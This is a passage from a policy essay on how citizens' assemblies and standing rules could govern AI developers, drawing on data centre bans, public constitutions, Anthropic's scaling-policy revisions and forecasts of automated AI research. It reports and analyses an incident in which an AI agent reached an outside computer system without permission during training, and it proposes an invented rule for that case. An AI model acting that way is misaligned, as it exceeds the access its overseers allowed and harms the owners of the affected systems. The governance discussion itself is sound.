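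Voters can still replace the officials who approve such projects. In Piqua, they recalled three commissioners who had backed Meta's centre. In Minnesota, where some cities had used nondisclosure agreements, opponents of data centres won council seats in several places, according to La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers*. New members can vote against any approvals a project still needs, but may not be able to withdraw those already granted.

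### Moving the capacity elsewhere

When a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in another town. The developer interested in Cassville was also considering sites in Indiana and North Dakota, and the town's attorney thought that enough inconvenience might drive the developer away. A move to another site would satisfy residents worried about their own water and noise, but it would do little to limit the computing capacity available for AI.

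A developer that moves still has to find another site with enough power and start the approvals again, which becomes harder as more places adopt limits. The National Law Review reports early signs that operating and fully approved data centres are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. Local bans could therefore strengthen the companies that built first, which few opponents would have intended.

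A state can prevent developers from moving projects between its towns, and some states have tried. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and campaigners then turned to local ballots, according to MultiState. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium on data centre projects until the state has more thorough regulations. A pause would give Texans time to deliberate on those regulations, but developers could use that time to secure land in another state.

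## Public deliberation over standing rules for AI models and developers

Harwood's charter amendment came too late for the data centre under construction but would have governed later projects. A standing rule adopted ahead of the next incident could likewise specify what AI developers must show before they restart training.

This works only if the rule lasts. Let *P* again be the process time, and let *T* be the time from the decision to convene the process to the day the rule stops being useful, either because the developer drops it or new models make it irrelevant. If the developer adopts the rule as soon as the participants finish, the rule is in use for *T* − *P*. A 130-day process on a subject that changes completely after 180 days gives 50 days of use. *T* must be more than twice *P* for the rule to be in use longer than it took to make, which means more than 260 days for a 130-day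 process.

A rule about one model would usually be outdated by the time public deliberation finished, because the developer would probably have released a newer model. A rule about how much risk a developer may impose on other people could easily still be relevant, because it depends little on which model is newest.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

People who propose a citizens' assembly on AI may have different jobs in mind for it. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, distinguishes four: stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing the response to an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately.

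Xiyue would have assemblies state values and review conduct. Neither task usually requires a fast answer, and both depend on judgments that citizens can make as well as specialists can. The essay cites the French climate convention, whose members turned an emissions target into proposals while considering who should bear the burden. Xiyue would leave diagnosis to specialists because it is urgent and technical, and sharing the details with an assembly could spread dangerous information.

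Emergencies are harder to assign because someone has to act quickly, but the public also has a claim to decide what that person may do. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials can act at once within them.

In OpenAI's September incident, this approach would have left engineers to find the misconfigured network service and staff to stop the run. An assembly held before the incident could have decided what staff may do without asking anyone, and one held afterward could have judged whether it was acceptable to announce the restart 22 days late. Reviewing conduct has no deadline, though the reviewers may have to work from a redacted account. Xiyue argues that assemblies review conduct well but gives no evidence, and the French convention is an example only of an assembly stating values. Some of the technical work also involves value judgments,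 such as OpenAI's choice of which test scores would count as worrying.

### The public constitution of 2023

Developers have tried several times to involve the public in writing rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles that a developer uses in training. The model judges which of its possible responses better fits a principle and learns to prefer responses of that kind.

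For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis in which they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

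To choose among these, the researchers used a measure that protects minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, *A* and *B*. The score of a statement is the estimated probability that a member of *A* agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for *B*:

score = *p*(*A* agrees) × *p*(*B* agrees)

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.38, even if the first group is so large that a big majority of all participants agree. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other, which scores 0.72, would have just missed it.

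About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

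The exercise shows that a developer can train a working model on principles from the public. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because participants wrote and voted on statements but did not discuss them in groups or question experts. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and say these trade-offs need much more human input. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution.

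*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model that it released. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says that a small internal team produced it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The public's principles weren't outdated by then, but Anthropic had never committed to using them.

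### Meta's forums and OpenAI's Model Spec

Meta's Community Forums come closer to deliberation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run them as deliberative polls, with representative samples from several countries. The first forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

Two later forums dealt with generative AI. Landemore puts attendance at more than 1,000 at each, while *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) gives a total of 1,500 people from six countries. Siu helps run the Stanford lab, so her figure may be more accurate, unless the two are counting different events. Participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. Ovadya and colleagues note that the forums only inform Meta's policies and products, and the company makes the decisions. In September 2025, Siu announced a similar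 forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies.

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's next attempt concerned its Model Spec, which defines how it wants its models to behave. According to the company's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people may disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism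 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed some, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. Proposals that affected the highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. Participants had not read the Model Spec or weighed one principle against another, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that further deliberation and expert advice are needed before more consequential changes.

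OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published on 12 February 2025, that it had already been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It reported the results of its collective alignment project 196 days later, on 27 August. If the pilots were part of that project, it took longer than a typical 130-day deliberative process, even though it required no meetings.

Ovadya and colleagues rank such arrangements by how much power a company gives up. At level 0 it decides alone, and at level 1 the public informs its decision. At level 2 the public writes a complete rule, which takes effect unless the company vetoes it under criteria set in advance. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4 the company also commits to starting a binding process automatically when a stated condition is met, and at level 5 the public process controls when and how such decisions are made.

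The public constitution and Meta's forums on AI were at level 1, and OpenAI's collective alignment fits the same description. Anthropic could have reached level 2 without a longer process by publishing in advance its criteria for accepting or rejecting the results. All three efforts covered how a model should behave, but not when a company should train, test, release or pause one.

### The European Code of Practice

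The European Union's Code of Practice deals with developers' conduct. Independent experts drafted it, while companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions. The work took just over 11 months, from the opening of the European Commission's consultation on 30 July 2024 to the Code's publication in July 2025.

The Code took eleven months, longer than the Irish assembly took from mandate to recommendations, so the Commission could have held a citizens' assembly in that time. It instead consulted stakeholders, who chose to take part and often had a direct interest in the outcome. They could supply technical knowledge that a random sample lacks, but their comments don't show what the wider public would accept.

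The Code affected developers more than the three company efforts did, because companies that sign it agree to assess risks and report to the AI Office.

### A worked conditional commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic built the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around conditional commitments, one of which led to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. The policy had some of the effect Anthropic wanted. In a post on the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better software for blocking dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

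The following rule is invented, but it addresses the kind of incident that led to OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | During training or testing, an AI agent reaches a computer system outside the company without permission |
| Measurement | The company keeps records that agents cannot alter; an alarm counts as a breach unless staff show within 30 minutes that it is false |
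| Action | Stop every run that gives a model the same kind of access; tell the owners of the affected system within three days; restart only after an outside reviewer has checked the repair, and announce the restart that day |
| Review date | 12 months after adoption, or after the third breach if that comes sooner; the rule stays in force until another replaces it |

The trigger is an event, and whether an event has happened is easier to establish than a level of capability. An assembly could decide on the three-day period, the outside check and the public announcement, since these depend on what the company owes other people. Engineers would have to define "the same kind of access" and say how quickly they can recognise a false alarm.

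In September 2026, the rule would have required OpenAI's staff to stop the run within 30 minutes of the alarm rather than hours later. It would also have allowed a restart on 1 October only if a reviewer had finished checking the repair. The public would have learned of the restart that day.

To have a replacement ready for a 12-month review date, organisers of a 130-day process would have to start by day 235, less than eight months after the rule's adoption. The old rule stays in force in the meantime because otherwise a developer could escape it by delaying the review. Ovadya and colleagues describe another option, in which a decision is binding for two years or until a stated condition occurs, such as a model passing a particular benchmark. This keeps an outdated rule from staying in force, but there may be no rule in place after the decision expires.

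### Frazier's council of 100 citizens

A council that stays in office could revise its rules without a new lottery each time. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes one for the United States, with 100 randomly selected citizens serving two-year terms. Before taking office, they would receive a three-month briefing on AI. Experts in government and industry would write the materials, and the government's testing centre, CAISI, would probably have a central role.

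The council would select three model constitutions but not draft any. Developers and research organisations could submit candidates, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. CAISI would test how models behaved under each. Developers would then have to train their models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts that set this condition. They could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up the contracts.

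The selected constitutions would stay in place for two years. If new capabilities made one inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments, and the next council could keep, amend or replace all three.

This timetable passes the durability test comfortably. If the lottery takes two months and the choice takes one month after the briefing, *P* is six months. With two years in use, *T* is 30 months, or five times *P*. An amendment during the term would be faster because the members would already be in place and briefed.

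The council would save time by leaving the drafting to others, but could choose only from the drafts submitted. CAISI would influence both what members learned and when they reconvened. Frazier calls the plan a sketch that may contain fatal flaws. Even if the plan worked, the council would have no say over a training run or a release date unless its task were wider, because a constitution governs a model's behaviour. Frazier's use of contracts could extend to safety frameworks, for instance by requiring suppliers to keep a rule like the one in the table.

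### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company may also abandon a standing rule that it made. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026.

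| Version | Took effect | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |

Four of these seven versions lasted less than the 130 days that a typical deliberative process takes. But a new version doesn't change every rule. The pledge survived three revisions and lasted 889 days, almost seven times as long as a typical process, so it would have passed the durability test if an assembly had written it.

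The pledge still ended before the cases where it would have mattered most. Anthropic put the required safeguards in place for its models in May 2025, but expected those for the next levels to be much harder to achieve. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". It rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels. A conditional commitment is easy to keep while its trigger is far away, so how long it has lasted is weak evidence of whether it will hold when the trigger is near.

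Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring very costly safeguards or a pause.

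Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a narrower promise to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments that Anthropic can't yet match. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

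It is debatable how firm the original pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, but pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. The first version also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nonetheless thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from any developer were worthless.

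Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a pledge Anthropic wouldn't follow. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it considers them justified. But they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and a pause would have been a stronger warning to governments than a report.

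These reports could help an assembly review conduct, a task Xiyue would give it. If the assembly began a 130-day process when one report came out, it would finish at about the time of the next, and could judge whether the company's reasons were acceptable. But it could not stop the company from changing the policy. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no time to consider it beforehand.

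A longer notice period, requiring Anthropic to announce any weakening of its rules 130 days ahead, would let people deliberate before the change and still let the company strengthen its safeguards at once. But Anthropic could later abolish the notice period too, unless a contract or law required it. Legislation has made part of the policy more durable. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European rules. California's law now requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework even if they no longer want one, though it does not include Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

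### Vague triggers, surprises and outdated rules

Even a company that wants to keep its word may not know whether the condition has been met. Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

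An assembly could write a rule for cases of doubt, requiring every developer to apply extra safeguards to a model until it can rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The uncertainty would remain, but the company would bear the burden of proof. In its new policy, Anthropic similarly recommends that developers across the industry give a "strong argument" that a model is safe, rather than a particular test result. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about which arguments are strong enough, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge them.

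Some dangers won't be in the rules. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped its predecessor's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as a capability under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A list of specific dangers will always have gaps. A general rule, such as one requiring an outside review before staff lift any emergency restriction, would cover new dangers too. A standing panel like Toronto's could then take up the new danger within about nine weeks.

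New capabilities can also make the reason for an earlier decision obsolete. In 2023, Huang and colleagues discarded the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot had no way to report anything. That reason no longer applied by February 2026, when Anthropic's models could browse the web, run code and use computers, although the public's views on the statement had not gone out of date. Whether a model should report a crime had become a practical question.

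Rules about tests tend to become outdated faster than rules about results. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for comprehensive evaluations every three months. The second version extended the interval to six months because the company had found that the shorter schedule led its teams to prioritize frequent testing. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, since the most accurate ones changed too often. Frazier similarly advises legislators to regulate outcomes rather than features such as the number of parameters in a model. An assembly that set an acceptable level of harm and left the choice of test to specialists would need to meet less often, though it would have to trust them to choose well.

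### Small panels and organised groups

Critics of citizens' assemblies question whether a small random sample should have such a central role. In their view, democracy depends on lasting organisations, such as parties, unions and civic associations, whose members have interests to defend and will have to deal with one another again. These groups bargain, accept losses because they may win later, and put pressure on those in power. Members of a randomly selected panel reason together for a short time and then go home. They may reach a sensible conclusion, but no organisation remains that can force anyone to act on it.

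If an assembly had written Anthropic's pledge, for example, its members would probably have dispersed long before February 2026, and the company could have dropped the pledge just as easily. A union of AI workers, a consumer group or a legislature with a stake in the rule would still have been there to object.

Organised groups represent people who already know that a decision affects them, but few people know this about a future AI model. Groups can also take a long time to agree. In the United States, doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for a decade over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys before they reached a rough consensus. Few rules about a particular kind of AI model would still be relevant after ten years.

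A citizens' assembly can propose a rule and organised groups can defend it. Ireland did this with abortion, where parliament and the voters took up the assembly's recommendations. The law came 20 months after the assembly's vote, so an AI rule made the same way would have to address something that still mattered almost two years later.

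## Forecasts of faster AI research and plans for deliberation under an unknown deadline

How much AI will change in the next two years depends partly on how much of the work of building it is done by AI systems.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, presents evidence that this shift has begun. The furthest point of the shift would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Jack Clark considers recursive self-improvement the likely next step.

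### How automated research could shorten decision windows

Developers spend much of the time before a release on experiments, and AI agents can run many of these at once. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. That much work would take one person 20 working weeks, but agents working in parallel can do it in days. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

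Faster experiments could bring the next model sooner. In the tracker that R&D World cites, the median gap between frontier releases had already fallen to 49 days in 2026. The meetings of an average deliberative process are spread over 46 days, so a new model could easily arrive between the first meeting and the last. But a shorter gap doesn't prove that decision windows are shorter. A developer that plans each release for five months can still release a model every seven weeks by planning three at a time on staggered schedules.

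AI systems may also take over some of the decisions. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and an automated reviewer was reading proposed changes. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude produces it. A company in that position could slow down or let AI approve more of the work. If it let AI approve more, some decisions would take seconds and no person would know about them beforehand, so the public could influence them only through a rule about what an AI may approve by itself.

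Whether companies will trust AI with larger choices depends on its judgment. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, the figures show that the models are improving but not that they have better judgment than the researchers.

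### Steps that may stay slow

Faster research shortens only the research part of developing a model. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Suppose a developer needs 100 days to produce a model, 60 for research and programming and 40 for everything else, such as training, safety tests and approval. If AI made the research and programming four times as fast, they would take 15 days and the model would take 55. Even if they took no time, the model would still take 40 days.

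Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the new total is this fraction of the old one:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

With *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 4, the result is 0.55.

Construction would probably remain the slowest step, since a data centre takes more than a year to build. Anthropic also names chip manufacturing, the expansion of electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on AI progress. AI can design a laboratory study of biological risk in an afternoon, but participants still need weeks to carry out the physical procedures. Human sign-off, by contrast, slows decisions only while a company or a law requires it. A company whose board meets once a month could avoid waiting for the next meeting by letting an executive decide.

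### How many doublings fit into an assembly

METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete by itself, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table shows the results of applying both rates to some of the processes described above.

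| Period | Length | Doublings at four months | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll with 5 weeks' preparation | 35 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Typical deliberative process | 130 days | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Citizens' assembly, first to last meeting | 47 weeks | 2.7 | 6.5 times | 2.9 times |
| Citizens' assembly with 12 weeks' preparation | 59 weeks | 3.4 | 10.5 times | 3.8 times |
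| Irish assembly's vote to law | 20 months | 5 | 32 times | 7.2 times |

Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. If an assembly's briefing material described a model like that at the first meeting, and the trend held, the best models at the last meeting 47 weeks later could manage tasks that take a person about 78 hours, or almost two working weeks. An expert who told members in the first month that staff check a model's work every day or so might have to return to say they now check it every two weeks.

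Organisers would have to revise the description of current models every four months, or twice during the meetings, to keep it accurate to within a factor of two. They could also write options that don't depend on the date. For example, members could discuss what a developer should have to show before letting a model do a week's work unsupervised, whether or not such a model exists yet.

Being able to complete tasks six times as long doesn't make a model six times as dangerous, and the trend in task length is itself uncertain. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's recent measurements are therefore a poor guide to whether the doubling continues. The doubling rate also depends on which models one compares. In Anthropic's own examples, task length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to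 an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The first increase implies a doubling about every 2.7 months, and the second a doubling every four months.

### Research speed and decision speed

These figures describe what models can do and how much researchers produce. They don't measure how quickly a company decides to train or release a model. The idea that those decisions will also speed up is an inference, and one to treat with caution, because in 2026 OpenAI twice paused training and Anthropic postponed a run while their models were improving fast. Automation could even give a company more time to decide, if AI finished the safety tests early and the company kept to its planned release date, though competition makes that unlikely.

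Anthropic forecasts that, if the trend holds, models in 2027 could handle tasks that take a person weeks. It also gives reasons progress might slow. Growth that looks exponential may flatten, larger training runs may not produce the judgment of a great researcher, and chips or electricity may run short. Anthropic includes this possibility "for completeness" but doubts it, because it has not yet seen any of its measures level off. It is more worried about a future in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results, because institutions would have much less time to adapt.

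Anthropic sells the product it is describing, and outsiders can't check most of the internal data. It acknowledges some of the weaknesses, for example that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude also judged whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded.

Fortune (2026) took the essay to mean that Anthropic believes the time left for meaningful deliberation on AI safety is shrinking. Anthropic planned to bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society in the following months.

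### Landemore's three layers

A plan that produces nothing until the end is risky if nobody knows how much time is left. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that would steer AI to society's benefit. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, objected in August that the signatories had given the public no part in this work, and she proposed a way to include the public.

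Landemore would prefer to hold in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. She had already called for planning on this scale, and thought new government agencies for AI could be only part of the answer (Landemore, 2023). But she now doubts there is time, so her plan has three layers that run at different speeds.

In the first layer, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution within months, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second layer, people would discuss the draft with one another online in real time, with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies would meet over several years, with referendums where possible, and a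 global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

A simple model shows the advantage. Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving each month and the expected wait is *M* months. The probability that a layer taking *t* months finishes before the deadline is then e^(−*t*/*M*). The table assumes an expected wait of 24 months and uses durations invented to fit Landemore's descriptions.

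| Layer | Invented duration | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | 6 months | 78% |
| Online deliberation | 12 months | 61% |
| Assemblies in many countries | 36 months | 22% |

An organiser who ran only the assemblies would have nothing to show in 78% of cases, compared with 22% for one who started all three layers at once. A longer expected wait would narrow the difference. The model doesn't account for the quality of the results, and it assumes that the layers don't compete for money or attention. But governments might treat the quick draft as sufficient and never pay for the assemblies.

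Frazier's council would deal with the same uncertainty by staying in office between decisions, while Landemore's plan would keep a draft ready. Unlike a draft, a standing council can answer a question nobody foresaw, but someone has to create the council first.

Parts of the plan have precedents. Anthropic's week of interviews with 81,000 users resembles the first layer, and Landemore calls Meta's 2022 forum a preview of the second. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels, who edits the magazine that published Landemore's plan, compares the second layer with Engaged California, a state platform that uses AI to help residents deliberate about AI's effects on work and society. Engaged California serves a single state, while Landemore's online deliberation would have to work across many languages and political systems.

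### Who would take part

OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, and Meta and Google reported about as many for their own assistants. Landemore relies on this reach because no government has two-way contact with so many people. She accepts that the users may not represent humanity and that a text based on their answers would have limited legitimacy.

Asking more users would not solve this. Suppose a quarter of the world's adults use chatbots, and 60% of users but only 40% of everyone else want AI systems to give medical advice. Support among all adults is then 45%. A survey of a billion users would still show 60% support, while a random sample of 1,000 adults would usually come within about three points of 45%. A small lottery could therefore correct the first layer cheaply, without waiting for the assemblies.

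Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. The comparison is weakest in the situation the first layer is meant for, because if time runs out after a few months, there will be no later version of the text in which to correct anything.

The models that summarise the answers may add bias. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 frontier models with survey responses from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. They also tended to understate moral differences between cultures. Landemore proposes having several models debate the draft, so that outsiders can examine a record of their disagreements. This would expose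 biases particular to one model, but if all the models lean toward individualism, the debate may not reveal that bias.

### Running the consultation on company platforms

Companies would own the platforms in the first layer and the models that interpret the answers. They would also have a financial interest in the outcome, because asking what AI should never do could lead to a ban on something they sell. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* describes deliberation inside AI companies as "promising, but constrained", and warns more generally that commercial actors are writing the terms of their own regulation.

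Landemore concedes that a handful of companies would control the models even if several took part, and she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process. This protects the last layer much better than the first. A company could also make the first layer more trustworthy, without adding much time, by letting an outside body write the questions and publish the anonymised answers, which other researchers could then summarise with different tools.

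The companies would also have to agree to take part. Landemore appeals directly to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and argues that the will is missing. Gardels finds it hopeful that Anthropic chose Tino Cuéllar, who helped design Engaged California, as its chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar has said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, though Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution without asking its users.

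### A constitution without legal force

No court could enforce the finished document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate but which governments and campaigners invoke, so that violating it damages a state's reputation. She also expects that those who refuse to join would be excluded from joint safety research or from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power.

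Both mechanisms would be hard to use under a short deadline. By Landemore's own account, the declaration gained its weight over decades. Exclusion could work sooner, but only if the governments and companies that control chips and research agreed to impose it. The document would be meant to restrain the most powerful of them.

Governments could give such a citizens' text more force by tying it to something companies want, such as federal contracts, as in Frazier's plan, or market access. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, President Macron argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

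Campaigners are also trying to get citizens into existing diplomatic meetings. Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be part of international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, which would begin with climate. Adding AI to its agenda might save much of the time needed to found a new institution.

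### The 2026 calls to slow down

While Landemore was asking what AI is for, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to moderate the pace at which their models improve. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and proposed coordination on safety limits, first among democracies and then worldwide. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same pledge about evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

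President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hendrix also compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in question wording may explain part of the range. A deliberative process could add what the polls leave out, such as how long a delay people would accept and what they would give up for it.

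Slowing frontier AI development also requires a way to measure its speed. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to a pause. METR's difficulty with Mythos Preview supports his claim about measurement. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capability, but it would not cover improvements from better methods.

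### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 23 September 2026) explains why agreement among chief executives doesn't end the race. American companies oppose binding limits because China might overtake them, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that their own restraint would give the other an advantage. The essay compares this to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory named after a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter who stops trusting the others will leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal.

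The table puts invented numbers on the choice facing one country. Higher numbers are better for it.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The country should slow down when 4*q* > 2 + *q*, or when *q* is above two thirds. Better information about the rival could raise *q* from 50% to 70%, and the country would then choose to slow down without anyone forcing it to.

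The argument depends on racing alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang believe that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Trump's remark suggests that he values winning much more than they do. If so, no assurance about China's behaviour would change his mind, though an assembly might still persuade voters that the lead is worth less than he thinks.

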